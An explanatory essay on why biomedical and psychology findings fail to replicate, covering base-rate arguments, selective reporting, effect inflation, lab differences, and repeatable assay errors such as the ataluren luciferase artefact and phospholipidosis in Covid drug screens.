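Biologists often report that they performed an experiment three times, but this can mean several things. Olavo Amaral, who leads the Brazilian initiative, described three of them to Bradford in *Brazilian Scientists Evaluate Reproducibility in Biomedical Research*. A laboratory might run the whole experiment on three different days with fresh generations of cells. It might grow three cultures and test them all on the same day. Or it might take three small samples from one culture, which mainly shows how precisely it can measure that culture.

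Running the experiment on different days is the best of the three, because it tests whether the result survives day-to-day changes in the cells and in how the work is done. None of the three can reveal a problem that is always present in that laboratory, such as a mislabelled drug, an unusual batch of cells or faulty software. A second laboratory might reveal such a problem, provided it doesn't use the same materials and methods.

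The difference can be put into numbers. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of the true effect from one laboratory to another, and $V$ the variance of each laboratory's estimate due to sampling. If $m$ laboratories run the same experiment, the standard error of their average, as an estimate of the effect in laboratories generally, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2 + V}{m}}$$

In the invented drug experiment, one laboratory with 20 samples per group found a standardized difference of 0.80 and calculated a standard error of 0.33. If effects vary between laboratories with a $\tau$ of 0.3, accounting for that variation raises the standard error to 0.44. The confidence interval then runs from −0.07 to 1.67, so the result is no longer significant.

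Using 200 samples per group in one laboratory would lower the standard error only to 0.32, because extra samples reduce $V$ but not $\tau$. Three laboratories with 20 samples per group would lower it to 0.26, using 120 samples in total instead of 400. A single laboratory cannot estimate $\tau$ from its own data, which is why its p-values usually leave out $\tau$.

In *Testing the reproducibility and robustness of the cancer biology literature by robot*, Roper and colleagues (2022) provide data on the gap between the two kinds of repeat. They used software to search more than 12,000 papers for statements that a drug changes the activity of a gene in breast cancer, and selected 74. Two teams then tested these statements on two widely used breast cancer cell lines with Eve, an automated laboratory system, using closely related but different protocols.

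The researchers found significant evidence that 43 of the 74 statements (58%) were repeatable, meaning that the effect recurred under the same conditions. They found significant evidence that only 22 (30%) were reproducible or robust, meaning that the effect also held when the team or the conditions changed.

The robot tested general statements and did not copy each original experiment, so the 30% is not directly comparable with the other replication rates. A drug might change a gene's activity at a dose or in a type of breast cancer cell that the teams did not try. But both teams used the same robot, so they were less independent than two separate laboratories, and a fault in it could have affected both.

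Eve's designers built it as a "robot scientist" that forms hypotheses, tests them and uses the results to choose the next experiment. Roper and colleagues switched off that loop because their hypotheses came from published papers. If Eve had tested its own hypotheses, it could have rerun each experiment many times at little cost, but all the repeats would still have come from one laboratory.

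## Why positive results fail to hold up

Researchers have offered four main explanations for failed replications. Most hypotheses that scientists test may be false. Selective analysis and reporting may raise the false-positive rate well above 5%. Real effects may look larger than they are, because researchers mostly publish statistically significant estimates. Finally, the second laboratory may work under different conditions or with less skill.

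All four can operate at once, but they have different implications for the drug hypothesis. If the main problem is false hypotheses, a well-run experiment is as informative as it looks, and a plausible hypothesis that passes one is probably true. But the experiment is weak evidence, even for a plausible hypothesis, if the main problem is selective reporting.

### Most tested hypotheses may be false

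In *Understanding the Replication Crisis as a Base Rate Fallacy*, the philosopher Alexander Bird (2021) argues that many replications would fail even if every scientist did excellent work. He imagines a Professor S, who works in a new field with little theory to guide her. Only 10% of her hypotheses are true, but her experiments detect 95% of the true ones and wrongly confirm only 5% of the false ones. As a result, 68% of her positive results are true. When other scientists try to replicate those results, about a third fail, and she looks careless although she has done nothing wrong.

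Bird thinks that medicine and psychology resemble Professor S's field more than they resemble physics. Physicists expected to find the Higgs boson because a theory with very strong experimental support predicted it. By contrast, two large trials in 2012 tested bapineuzumab, an antibody against the plaques that build up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. Researchers were unsure whether the plaques caused the symptoms and, if they did, whether an antibody against them would help. Social psychologists often have even less theory to draw on. For example, one team tested whether people are more creative when sitting outside a large box, as in the phrase "thinking outside the box".

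False results can also make later hypotheses less likely to be true from the start, because researchers often model new ideas on published findings. A 2010 study proposed that standing in a powerful pose makes people feel powerful and take more risks. It cited an earlier finding that smiling increases enjoyment, but that finding later failed to replicate.

Bird prefers to use a stricter significance threshold where that is feasible. With a prior of 10%, Professor S would need a threshold of about 0.0056 for 95% of her positive results to be true. Particle physicists use a far stricter threshold, which a false hypothesis would pass about once in three million tests. Raising power helps less, because at the usual threshold it cannot raise the share of her positive results that are true above 69%.

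Bird's example doesn't fully account for the measured rates. If other laboratories repeated Professor S's positive results with 92% power, about 63% would replicate. The 2015 psychology project claimed the same power, but only 36% of the results it tested replicated. If the original experiments were as good as hers, the prior would have to be about 3% to produce that rate. Low power in the original studies could also explain the lower rate, since Bird cites evidence that power in psychology is only about 20% for small effects. With a prior of 10%, that would lower the PPV to 31%. But then the failures would be due partly to small experiments, not only to the difficulty of thinking up true hypotheses.

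### Priors differ between types of hypothesis

Autzen replied that biomedical hypotheses do not all have the same prior. Some have strong support even without a good underlying theory. By 1971, for example, five trials totaling about 300 patients had given good evidence that antibiotics prevent complications after colon surgery. A researcher who tested the same hypothesis later should have given it a high prior.

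Basing the prior on the wrong group can greatly change the estimated chance that a positive result is correct. Autzen gives the example of a gay man in London who tests positive for HIV on a test that detects 97% of infections but wrongly flags 10% of uninfected people. If the prior is the infection rate among all men in the United Kingdom, 2.3 per 1,000, he has a 2% chance of being infected. If it is the rate among gay and bisexual men in London, 135 per 1,000, the chance is 60%.

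For research, Autzen uses the priors that Ioannidis assigned to different types of study in 2005. The PPVs assume a false-positive rate of 5% and no bias:

| Type of study | Ioannidis's prior | Prior used for the PPV | Power | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized trial | 17% to 50% | 50% | 80% | 94% |
| Meta-analysis | 25% to 67% | 25% | 80% | 84% |
| Exploratory study of risk factors for disease | 9% | 9% | 80% | 62% |
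| Search through very many possible effects at once | 0.1% | 0.1% | 20% | 0.4% |

In the first three rows, most positive results are true, so low priors alone would not make most findings false. Bird could answer that he means the average prior across a field. Autzen responds that Bird would then need to know how common each type of hypothesis is, which Bird has not tried to work out. This makes Bird's explanation incomplete rather than wrong. Ioannidis's priors are informed guesses, and none covers ordinary laboratory experiments on cells or animals.

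### Attempts to estimate the prior

Several researchers have tried to estimate the prior in psychology from data. Anna Dreber and colleagues (2015) had other researchers bet on which results of the psychology project would replicate. They then used the betting prices, the significance threshold and the power of the experiments to calculate the probability that each hypothesis was true before its first test. The median was 9%. Valen Johnson and colleagues (2017) fitted a statistical model to the project's results and concluded that at least 90% of the hypotheses tested were false or concerned negligible effects. Bird takes his 10% from their analysis.

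Brent Wilson and John Wixted (2018) used the same project to compare two fields, and found that the prior was lower in social psychology than in cognitive psychology. The replication rates were 25% in social psychology and 50% in cognitive psychology. If the original experiments had 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, and the replications had 92% power, a rough calculation gives priors of about 2% and 7%. The prior may be lower in social psychology simply because social psychologists test riskier ideas.

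But the same two rates would arise if the prior were 7% in both fields and the false-positive rate were 16% in social psychology. All three estimates have this weakness because they infer the prior from actual or expected replications, which requires an assumption about the false-positive rate. Bird warns that estimating the prior from repeated tests would assume the explanation he is trying to support, which is a good reason not to treat Johnson's figure as independent evidence for Bird's argument.

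The statistician Andrew Gelman raised a more basic objection in a blog post on Dreber's work, *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research* (2015). He criticized labelling such hypotheses "true" or "false", and wrote that the probability of being true generally has "no real meaning". Bird, like Ingre and Nilsonne, thinks effects of exactly zero are plausible in randomized experiments. Gelman's objection is stronger for social psychology, where an effect may exist for some people and situations but not others, than for a drug that does nothing to a cell.

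### Selective analysis and reporting

A laboratory that tests a useless drug has a 5% chance of a positive result if it measures one outcome and analyses it in one way. If it has several chances and reports only the one that worked, the false-positive rate rises. With $k$ independent chances, it is

$$1 - 0.95^k$$

which is about 10% for two chances, 23% for five and 37% for nine. Different analyses of the same data usually overlap, so in practice it would take more of them to reach these rates. Researchers call this p-hacking, and it need not be deliberate. Someone who drops two odd samples and then sees a significant result may sincerely believe that the samples were contaminated.

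Researchers have plenty of room for such choices. In SCORE's robustness checks, about a quarter of the reanalyses did not reach the original conclusion. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* reports that other researchers assessed whether the reanalyses were statistically appropriate. An author who wanted a positive result could therefore often find a defensible analysis that gave one, though the project doesn't show how many did.

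Autzen's second objection is that Bird leaves out selective reporting. Autzen cites a study by Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin of large trials funded by the US heart institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 57% found a benefit, compared with 8% of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their plans before seeing the results. Registering a plan does not make a treatment less likely to work, so low priors cannot explain the drop.

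However, the drop is probably too large for selective reporting alone to explain. If treatments were equally likely to work in both periods and the trials had 80% power, more than half of the useless treatments tested before 2000 must have had positive results. Later trials may also have tested less promising treatments, or compared them with better standard care.

The 8% success rate also gives Bird some support. If registration kept the false-positive rate at its nominal level, it implies a prior of roughly 4% if that level is 5%, or roughly 7% if it is 2.5%, which counts only apparent benefits. The estimate is very uncertain because it comes from two successes in 25 trials, and a prior of nearly 30% would also be compatible with the data.

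Bird accepts that bad practice and fraud cause some false positives, but says nobody knows what proportion. He also argues that publication bias cannot explain failed replications by itself, because hiding negative results does not create false positives. He is right when separate laboratories each run one experiment, but a laboratory that repeats an experiment until the result is positive, and then reports only the last attempt, raises its false-positive rate just as much as one that tries several outcomes.

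### A study of better practices and its retraction

If bad practices cause many of the failures, better practices should raise the replication rate. John Protzko and colleagues seemed to have shown this in 2023. The Center for Open Science's *The decline effect* traces their project to a 2012 conference where psychologists and researchers of extrasensory perception discussed why effects often shrink with further study. Four laboratories then agreed to look for new findings in their usual way. When one had a promising result, it would run a large confirmatory study, and all four would repeat it under plans registered in advance.

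The project took six years and produced 16 new findings, according to UC Santa Barbara, one of the universities involved. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the results. *Scientific rigor proponents retract paper on benefits of scientific rigor* contrasts the reported replication rate of 86% with rates of 30% to 70% in some other analyses. Neuroscience News reported that the replication effects were on average 97% as large as the original ones, compared with about 50% in earlier projects.

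The journal retracted the paper in September 2024, after Bak-Coleman and Devezer submitted a critique and the editors investigated for more than seven months. Jessica (2024), in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, quotes the retraction notice, in which the editors objected that the paper misstated the hypotheses the project was designed to test. The team had not registered the measures and analyses behind the title's claim, although the paper said it had. The team also chose outcome measures and analyses when it already knew the data, and reported some of them incompletely.

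An earlier post on the same blog, *Of course its preregistered just give me a sec* (2023), pointed out that the registered plan did not mention any link between replicability and rigorous methods. The plan also did not define how the team would measure replicability, although it described many other calculations in detail.

Jessica, a computer scientist who reviewed the paper for the investigation, also found that it used the term "original discoveries" sometimes for the small pilot studies and sometimes for the confirmatory studies that followed. The team could credit rigorous methods for the whole process only if it had used them in the pilots too, but she could find registered plans for only a handful of the pilots.

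The editors allowed the team to submit a new paper. In a comment on Jessica's post, one of the critics wrote that the editors were inviting a different paper, perhaps on the decline effect, and not a revision of the retracted one. No new version appears to have come out by late 2026.

The retraction removes what looked like the best direct evidence of how much large samples and registered plans help, though it doesn't show that they are useless. Even if the team had reported everything correctly, the study would have been hard to interpret because it had no comparison group of laboratories using ordinary methods. The laboratories also chose which pilot results to pursue, so they may have achieved a high replication rate by picking findings that were likely to be true.

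### Selection for significance inflates real effects

A result can also fail to replicate when the hypothesis is true. In an experiment with 20 samples per group, a difference is significant only if it is larger than about 0.64 standard deviations. This threshold is the standard error when there is no effect, $\sqrt{2/20} = 0.316$, multiplied by 2.02, the critical value for samples of this size. If the drug's true effect is 0.3, the experiment can give a significant result in the right direction only by overestimating the effect by a factor of more than two. If only significant results are published, every published estimate of this effect from an experiment of this size will be more than twice the true size.

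The exaggeration depends on both the effect and the sample size:

| True effect | Samples per group | Smallest significant difference | Chance of a significant result | Average overestimate when significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 20 | 0.64 | 15% | about 170% |
| 0.3 | 80 | 0.31 | 47% | about 45% |
| 0.3 | 200 | 0.20 | 85% | about 10% |
| 0.8 | 20 | 0.64 | 70% | about 20% |

In the first row, the average significant estimate is about 0.8, which is what the first laboratory found for the drug. A journal reader would therefore expect to see a result like this if the true effect were 0.3. The result would also be ordinary if the true effect were 0.8, so the reader cannot tell from the estimate alone which effect is the true one.

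Published estimates will be too high if negative results stay unpublished, even when a laboratory registers its plan, runs one analysis and reports it honestly.

Inflation then causes failed replications, because teams often base their sample size on the original estimate. A team that wants 90% power to detect an effect of 0.8 needs about 34 samples per group. If the true effect is 0.3, that sample size gives only about 23% power, so the replication will usually fail to confirm a drug that works.

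Inflated original estimates almost certainly explain part of the typical fall in effect size, including among results that replicate. But they don't seem to explain most of the failures in the social sciences, where several projects found that the results that failed had an average effect close to zero in the replications. In laboratory biology, where replications are often small, inflated estimates could explain more of the failures.

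### Different conditions or less skill

If poor replication plans caused most of the failures, having experts correct the plans should prevent them. *Many Labs 5* (Ebersole, Mathur and colleagues, 2020) tested this on ten studies from the 2015 psychology project. Before any data came in, the original researchers had raised concerns about the plans for these ten replications, nine of which then failed. These studies were therefore among the most likely to have had good results that a bad replication missed.

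The team reran each study in two ways, with the 2015 plan and with a revised plan that the original authors or other experts had reviewed. In one study, the revised plan had children look for snakes among pictures of frogs instead of caterpillars. Another revised plan moved an experiment from Italy to the United States and replaced Italian materials with English ones. In a study about affirmative action, participants first watched a video on the subject because the authors worried that they might not know what it was.

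| Version of the ten studies | Median participants | Significant in the original direction | Median correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original studies | 76 | 10 | 0.37 |
| First replications | 86 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Repeated with the 2015 plans | 563 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Repeated with the revised plans | 630 | 2 | 0.05 |

If the original results had been accurate, about nine of the ten should have been significant with either plan. The experts' changes raised the average correlation by only 0.002, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.04. Even the top of that interval is a small fraction of the gap between the original and replication correlations.

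The two successes with revised plans are weak evidence that expert advice helps. In one, the revised plan gave a significantly larger correlation than the old plan, 0.09 compared with 0.02, but the original study had reported 0.27. With ten studies to compare, one such difference could easily be due to chance. When Ebersole and colleagues pooled all the data, including the original studies, four of the ten effects were significant and none had a correlation above 0.15. A few of the original hypotheses may therefore have been right about the direction of an effect but badly wrong about its size.

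Many Labs 5 is strong evidence against the claim that faulty plans explain most failures in psychology. It is weaker evidence on the role of skills that are hard to put into words, because reviewers can correct only the faults they can see. Such skills probably matter less in psychology, where participants often just read a text and answer questions, than in laboratory biology.

Five centres that tested identical cells and drugs got results that differed 200-fold, which is direct evidence that conditions and technique matter in biology. In the Brazilian project, laboratories that repeated the same MTT experiment disagreed with each other nearly as much as with the original. Differences between laboratories could therefore explain many failed replications, but the original laboratory was not necessarily right.

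### Why a replication rate cannot decide between the explanations

The cancer project's replication rate of 43% implied a PPV of about 48%. If the original experiments had 80% power, very different combinations of prior and false-positive rate fit that PPV:

| Prior | False-positive rate | PPV | Likelihood ratio | Positive results among all experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 5% | 48% | 16 | 9% |
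| 10% | about 10% | 48% | 8.3 | 17% |
| 30% | about 37% | 48% | 2.2 | 50% |

The first row represents Bird's explanation, in which the experiments are careful but the hypotheses are mostly false. In the last row, the hypotheses are fairly good but the experiments are poor, as if each laboratory had nine independent chances to get a significant result. Repeating the published positive results would give the same replication rate in all three cases.

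The other two explanations, inflated estimates and different conditions, widen the range further. If they had reduced the replications' power to 64%, the PPV would be 66%. With a false-positive rate of 5%, the prior would be about 11%, twice the prior in the first row.

Counting how many of all experiments come out positive, and comparing that share with the last column, could help tell the rows apart. The published literature can't provide this number because it leaves out unpublished experiments. In a sample of 200 social science papers, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* counted 3,066 results and estimated that 89.6% were significant, while even the last row predicts only 50%. If priors and power in the social sciences are anywhere near the values in the table, many negative results must have gone unpublished, or researchers must have turned them into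 positive ones. Registered experiments are more informative because researchers can count the failures as well as the successes.

How much a positive result supports a particular hypothesis depends heavily on which row applies. Suppose earlier evidence gives the drug hypothesis a prior of 20%. After one positive result, the probability that it is true is 80% if the laboratory's methods match the first row, 67% for the second and 35% for the third. Before relying on the result, a company should find out how many outcomes and analyses the laboratory tried, and whether it chose them before seeing the data.

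## Errors that repeat each time the experiment is run

Even if the laboratory ran only one analysis and chose it in advance, its result could be wrong because of a repeatable error, which is a fault in the method that produces the same wrong positive result each time the experiment is run. A replication that uses the same method has the same fault, so it would not reveal the error. Adding laboratories averages out the variation between them but does not remove an error they all share.

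Suppose five laboratories repeat the drug experiment and all find fewer surviving tumour cells in the treated samples. The hypothesis could still be wrong for any of these reasons:

- The signal does not come from what the assay is meant to measure. Many survival assays measure a colour or a glow, and the drug might change that without killing any cells. (A dispute over AI-predicted materials concerned a similar problem, the method used to identify the products.)
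- The effect is real but has another mechanism. At the dose tested, the drug might poison every kind of cell, not just the tumour's.
- The effect is real only in the model system. The drug might kill tumour cells in a dish, for the reason proposed, and do nothing in a patient.

### A brighter glow with the wrong cause

Premature stop signals in genes, which make a cell stop building a protein too early, cause about 10% of human genetic disease. A drug that made cells read past these signals could treat many conditions. *Therapeutic Opportunities in Overcoming Premature Termination Codons* describes how researchers found one candidate, ataluren, in 2007 by screening more than 800,000 compounds. They used cells carrying a gene for firefly luciferase, an enzyme that produces light, and the gene had a premature stop signal inserted. A cell that reads past the signal makes the complete enzyme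 and glows when given luciferin, the enzyme's fuel. Ataluren made the cells glow more.

McElroy, Nomura and colleagues (2013), in *A Lack of Premature Termination Codon Read-Through Efficacy of PTC124 (Ataluren)*, explain how this could happen even if the drug had no effect on stop signals. Cells occasionally read past a stop signal without help, so they always contain a little complete luciferase. Ataluren binds to this luciferase and slows its breakdown, so more of it accumulates. The drug also blocks the enzyme, which should dim the light, but at the end of the experiment the researchers add enough luciferin to displace the drug.

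McElroy and colleagues tested this explanation by giving ataluren to cells with a normal luciferase gene, which had no stop signal to read past. The glow rose to 185% of its usual level, about the same as the 174% in cells with the stop signal. By contrast, an antibiotic known to make cells read past stop signals raised the glow to 14,800% in the cells with the signal and didn't raise it in the cells without one. The team then put stop signals into the genes for several other proteins, including human collagen. The antibiotic increased production of all of these proteins, but ataluren didn't increase production of any of them.

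Other laboratories could have repeated the original test indefinitely and seen the brighter glow each time. The fault made the glow much weaker evidence than it had seemed, but it did not prove the hypothesis false. Some independent studies using other methods have found that ataluren does make cells read past stop signals, others have found little or no effect, and the question is still disputed.

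Many compounds can interfere with a read-out like this. *High-Throughput Screening to Predict Chemical-Assay Interference* reports that 6.6% of 8,305 chemicals inhibited luciferase. Between 0.4% and 2.7% fluoresced, depending on the colour measured and the conditions, which can cause false readings in assays that measure fluorescence.

### Compounds that clump together

Some compounds form tiny clumps in water, and proteins stick to them. These compounds do stop an enzyme from working in a test tube, but they can do the same to unrelated enzymes, so they are poor starting points for drugs. Adding detergent is a simple control because it breaks up the clumps but should not stop an ordinary inhibitor from working.

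*A high-throughput screen for aggregation-based inhibition in a large compound library* (2007) describes a test of 70,563 molecules against beta-lactamase, an enzyme that protects bacteria from penicillin and related antibiotics. Of the 1,274 molecules that inhibited the enzyme, 1,204 (95%) clearly lost their effect when the researchers added detergent. These clumping compounds were only 1.7% of the molecules tested, but they made up nearly all the hits because real inhibitors were even rarer. The researchers also bought 31 of the molecules separately and retested them, and 29 behaved as before.

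A follow-up, *Comprehensive mechanistic analysis of hits from high-throughput and docking screens against beta-lactamase* (2008), examined the other 70 hits. Twenty-five were beta-lactams, the chemical family that includes penicillin, and acted strongly on the enzyme. Another 12 reacted with proteins indiscriminately, and the remaining 33 either formed clumps or gave results that did not recur. So only about 2% of the original hits were what the screen was meant to find, and these were all beta-lactams, which were already known to interact with the enzyme.

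A high replication rate can be misleading, as a search for drugs against SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes Covid-19, shows. *Identifying SARS-CoV-2 antiviral compounds by screening for small molecule inhibitors* retested 33 compounds that had seemed to block one of the virus's enzymes. Under the original conditions, 27 of them (82%) worked again, a higher rate than any of the large replication projects found for significance in the original direction. The researchers then added detergent, which breaks up clumps of compound, and changed two other conditions to make the test more realistic. Only five of the 27 kept their strength, though clumping may not explain all 22 failures because the other conditions also changed.

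### Antiviral drugs that worked through a side effect

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, laboratories tested existing drugs on infected cells, hoping to find a treatment quickly. By 2021, they had reported that more than 1,900 drugs and experimental compounds acted against the virus in the laboratory. Almost all of these act on human proteins, so it was unclear why so many would stop a new virus.

Tummino, Rezelj and colleagues (2021), in *Drug-induced phospholipidosis confounds drug repurposing for SARS-CoV-2*, began with the hypothesis that some of the drugs worked by binding to human proteins called sigma receptors. They tested more than 50 molecules and found that strong binding did not predict a strong antiviral effect. A modified version of one drug no longer bound to the receptors but still stopped the virus. The antiviral molecules instead had two chemical properties in common, a positive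 charge and high solubility in fat.

Drugs of this type can cause phospholipidosis, a side effect in which fatty molecules called phospholipids build up inside cells. This may disrupt the small membrane bubbles in which the virus copies itself. Tummino and colleagues tested 19 drugs for the side effect. Sixteen caused it, and all 16 were antiviral. Of the other three, two had no antiviral effect and one apparently worked in some other way. Across different doses of the 16 drugs, the amount of virus fell as phospholipidosis increased ($R^2$ = 0.65, where 1 would be a perfect fit). The team then tested five more drugs that other laboratories had reported as antiviral, and all five caused phospholipidosis.

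The researchers gave mice four of the most potent of these drugs and infected them with the virus. After three days, the drugs had made little difference to the amount of virus in the lungs, although drug levels there were high enough that they should have worked. In the same experiment, remdesivir, an antiviral drug that does not depend on phospholipidosis, reduced the virus by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Each drug group had only four mice, but an effect as large as remdesivir's would have been hard to miss. A higher dose of one of the four drugs, given for 15 days, also failed. The mice in that test showed no visible phospholipidosis in the lungs or spleen, so the experiment does not rule out that this side effect could fight the virus in an animal. Still, strong results in cells were a poor guide to what these drugs would do in mice.

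By then, drugs of this chemical type had entered 316 clinical trials as possible Covid-19 antivirals. Tummino and colleagues estimated, very roughly, that the trials had cost more than $6 billion. Researchers could have spotted the problem with many of the drugs beforehand by running a cheap test for phospholipidosis in cells.

It is less clear how many of the antiviral hits phospholipidosis explains. Tummino and colleagues estimated this from chemical structure. Of 310 hits from 12 screens, 60% had the charge and fat solubility typical of drugs that cause phospholipidosis, and 34% also resembled a drug known to cause it. Kuzikov, Kalman and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental and machine learning-based exploration of repurposed drugs reveals chemical features*, measured phospholipidosis directly for 5,228 drugs and drug candidates and found it in about 3%. The share was 5.7% among compounds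 that had protected cells from the virus in one earlier screen and 7.1% among those that had done so in another, and phospholipidosis was not significantly correlated with protection. They counted only strong phospholipidosis at a single dose, so they probably missed some cases. Still, their results suggest that phospholipidosis accounts for a smaller share of the hits than Tummino and colleagues thought.

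### Effects that depend on the choice of cells

Diesendorf, Roll and colleagues (2023), in *Drug-induced phospholipidosis is not correlated with the inhibition of SARS-CoV-2*, challenged the explanation that the drugs inhibit the virus by causing phospholipidosis. They tested eight of the drugs on Calu-3 cells, which come from a human lung tumour, and found almost no correlation between phospholipidosis and the antiviral effect. Chloroquine caused phospholipidosis but did not stop the virus. Tilorone reduced the virus about 80-fold while phospholipidosis fell. With eight drugs at one dose, the study could easily have missed a moderate correlation, but it is good evidence that phospholipidosis is neither necessary nor sufficient for the antiviral effect in these cells.

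Chloroquine is an example of an effect that is real only in the model system. It strongly inhibited SARS-CoV-2 in Vero cells, a widely used line of monkey kidney cells, but did not work in Calu-3 cells, a human lung line, or help patients. Any competent laboratory that repeated the experiment in Vero cells would probably have confirmed the result, and a company that relied on those repeats would still have chosen an ineffective treatment.

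Cancer researchers face the same problem. *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?* points out that their claims depend on fallible assumptions about how cells and animals relate to patients. Repeating an experiment in the same model does not test those assumptions. As many as 19 of 20 cancer drugs that enter clinical development never reach the market, but some fail for safety or commercial reasons, so this figure doesn't measure how often results in cells and animals fail to carry over to patients.

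### Why repeats in one assay stop helping

Suppose a share $s$ of false hypotheses triggers a fault that gives a positive result every time. The other false hypotheses give a positive result only by chance, with probability $\alpha$ in each experiment. The probability that a false hypothesis gives $n$ positive results in a row is then

$$s + (1-s)\alpha^n$$

As $n$ grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, but $s$ stays. A true hypothesis cannot give $n$ positive results with a probability above 1, so the likelihood ratio for an unbroken run of positive results is always below

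$$\frac{1}{s}$$

If $s$ is 3%, roughly the share of drugs that Kuzikov and colleagues found to cause phospholipidosis, the ceiling is about 33. With a prior of 10%, even a thousand positive results in the same assay could not raise the probability that the hypothesis is true above 79%.

The table shows how quickly the evidence reaches its limit. It assumes a 5% chance of a false positive in each experiment and that the fault affects true and false hypotheses equally often:

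| Positive results in a row | Likelihood ratio with no repeatable error, 80% power | With $s$ = 3%, 80% power | With $s$ = 3%, 99% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 10 | 13 |
| 2 | 256 | 20 | 30 |
| 3 | 4,096 | 17 | 32 |
| 5 | about 1 million | 12 | 32 |

With 80% power, the likelihood ratio falls after the second positive result. Five positive results in a row are fairly unlikely even if the hypothesis is true, whereas the fault produces a positive result every time. An unbroken run of positive results therefore starts to suggest the fault.

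Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, analysed the same effect in police line-ups. In their model, 1% of line-ups are biased, so that witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time whether or not he is guilty. If the prior is 50%, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95%. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. They argue that the same reasoning supports an ancient Jewish rule that a court had to acquit a defendant whom all its judges condemned.

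In this model, a single negative result among several positive ones would be reassuring, because it would rule out a fault that always produces a positive result. Real faults are less consistent, and if one produces positive results exactly as often as a real effect does, the ceiling of $1/s$ also applies to records with both positive and negative results.

The value of $s$ is hard to determine because repeating the same assay does not reveal it. The measured shares come from large collections of compounds and may be too low for hypotheses that someone has selected. A researcher or an AI system that looks for drugs similar to published hits may mostly find drugs with the same fault. If a third of the false hypotheses had this fault, the ceiling would be only 3.

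### A second test that works on a different principle

A second assay can raise the ceiling if drugs that trigger a fault in the first usually do not trigger one in the second. Let $q$ be the probability that a false hypothesis that triggers the first assay's fault also triggers a fault in the second. The share of false hypotheses that trigger both faults is $sq$, so the ceiling rises to $1/(sq)$. If 3% of false hypotheses trigger each assay's fault and the two faults are independent, $q$ is 3% and the ceiling is about 1,100.

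The benefit is large even with only two experiments. The next table uses a prior of 10%, 80% power and a 5% chance of a false positive in each:

| Two positive results from | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the hypothesis is true | Ceiling with further repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same assay | 20 | 69% | 33 |
| Two assays that share a third of the fault | 45 | 83% | 100 |
| Two assays with independent faults | 105 | 92% | about 1,100 |

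To recheck the drug hypothesis, a laboratory that first used a colour-based survival assay could count the cells under a microscope. *Target Engagement Assays in Early Drug Discovery* describes a similar practice in drug screening, where researchers often confirm a hit in several assays that work on different principles.

Tests that look different can still share a fault. Firefly luciferase and the luciferase of the sea pansy, a marine animal, are unrelated enzymes, but *Profile of the GSK Published Protein Kinase Inhibitor Set* warns that compounds in ordinary libraries can inhibit either. Changing the target may not remove the fault. According to *A Collection of Useful Nuisance Compounds (CONS) for Interrogation of Bioassay Integrity*, clumps of the antifungal drug clotrimazole inhibit three unrelated enzymes, and such clumps can also disturb signals in living cells.

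Controls such as detergent are cheaper than a second assay, but each one detects only the fault it was designed for, and it can miss some cases of that fault. One team looking for drugs against the parasite that causes Chagas disease built a separate test to catch compounds that interfere with luciferase. *Identification of Novel Trypanosoma cruzi Proteasome Inhibitors* reports that the test caught many of these compounds but missed others, probably because it used more of the enzyme's substrate than the main assay and so was less sensitive to some inhibitors. The test was also not designed to detect compounds that interfere in other ways, such as by binding to DNA. An assay that works on a different principle can expose faults nobody has thought of.

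The second test has to change whatever could have caused the error in the first. Counting cells under a microscope would show whether the drug really kills tumour cells, but a laboratory would also have to test healthy cells to see whether the drug is a general poison. Neither test would show whether it works in the body. Two different ways of measuring the virus in Vero cells would both have made chloroquine look effective.

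## Predicting which positive results will hold up

A replication rate is an average over results of very different quality. A company with one positive result for its drug could start from the rate in the most similar field, then adjust it for what it knows about its own result. The adjusted figure estimates the chance that the result will recur, whether because the drug works or because the repeat experiment contains the same error.

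### Features of the original result

The p-value is probably the most useful predictor that a reader can find in the paper itself. *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments* (Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues, 2019) compared 131 original results from psychology and economics with their replications, 56 of which (43%) succeeded. Results with smaller p-values replicated more often (rank correlation 0.38), as did results with larger effects (0.26).

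The p-value has to be far below 0.05 to make success likely, as Vu and Faridani's estimates for a repeat of the same size show:

| Original p-value | Economics experiments | Psychology | *Nature* and *Science* experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 19% | 16% | 7% |
| 0.05 | 25% | 22% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 40% | 37% | 23% |
| 0.005 | 46% | 44% | 33% |

Lowering the p-value from 0.10 to 0.05 adds only 3 to 6 percentage points to the chance that a result will hold up, though researchers often treat that step as the difference between a failed experiment and a successful one.

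In *Challenging the N-Heuristic* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), 215 professional psychologists rated criteria for judging whether a study will replicate, and they put sample size first. But when Li and colleagues compared 307 psychology results with their replications, the original sample size had no association with whether a result replicated (rank correlation −0.02), while the original effect size had a weak one (0.21).

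Larger samples increase power, but in these studies they tended to come with smaller effects (rank correlation −0.49). This may be because researchers use large samples to look for subtle effects. Selection for significance would also produce this pattern, because it inflates the estimates of small studies most. When Li and colleagues put sample size and effect size into one model, larger samples did predict success. The p-value reflects both, which may be why it is a better guide than either alone. Adding effect size to a model that already included the study's design explained only about 3% more of the variation in outcomes.

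Study design was more strongly associated with replication. In the same data, the odds of replicating were about five times as high for studies that tested each participant under every condition as for studies that compared separate groups.

Claims about a single effect, such as "the drug kills tumour cells", also replicate more often than claims about an interaction between two variables, such as "the drug kills tumour cells only if they carry a certain mutation". In Altmejd and colleagues' data, 8 of 41 interactions (20%) replicated, compared with 48 of the other 90 results (53%). They suspect that some researchers who fail to find an overall effect go looking for one in part of the data. But interactions also take larger samples to detect, so the replications may have missed more real interactions than real single effects.

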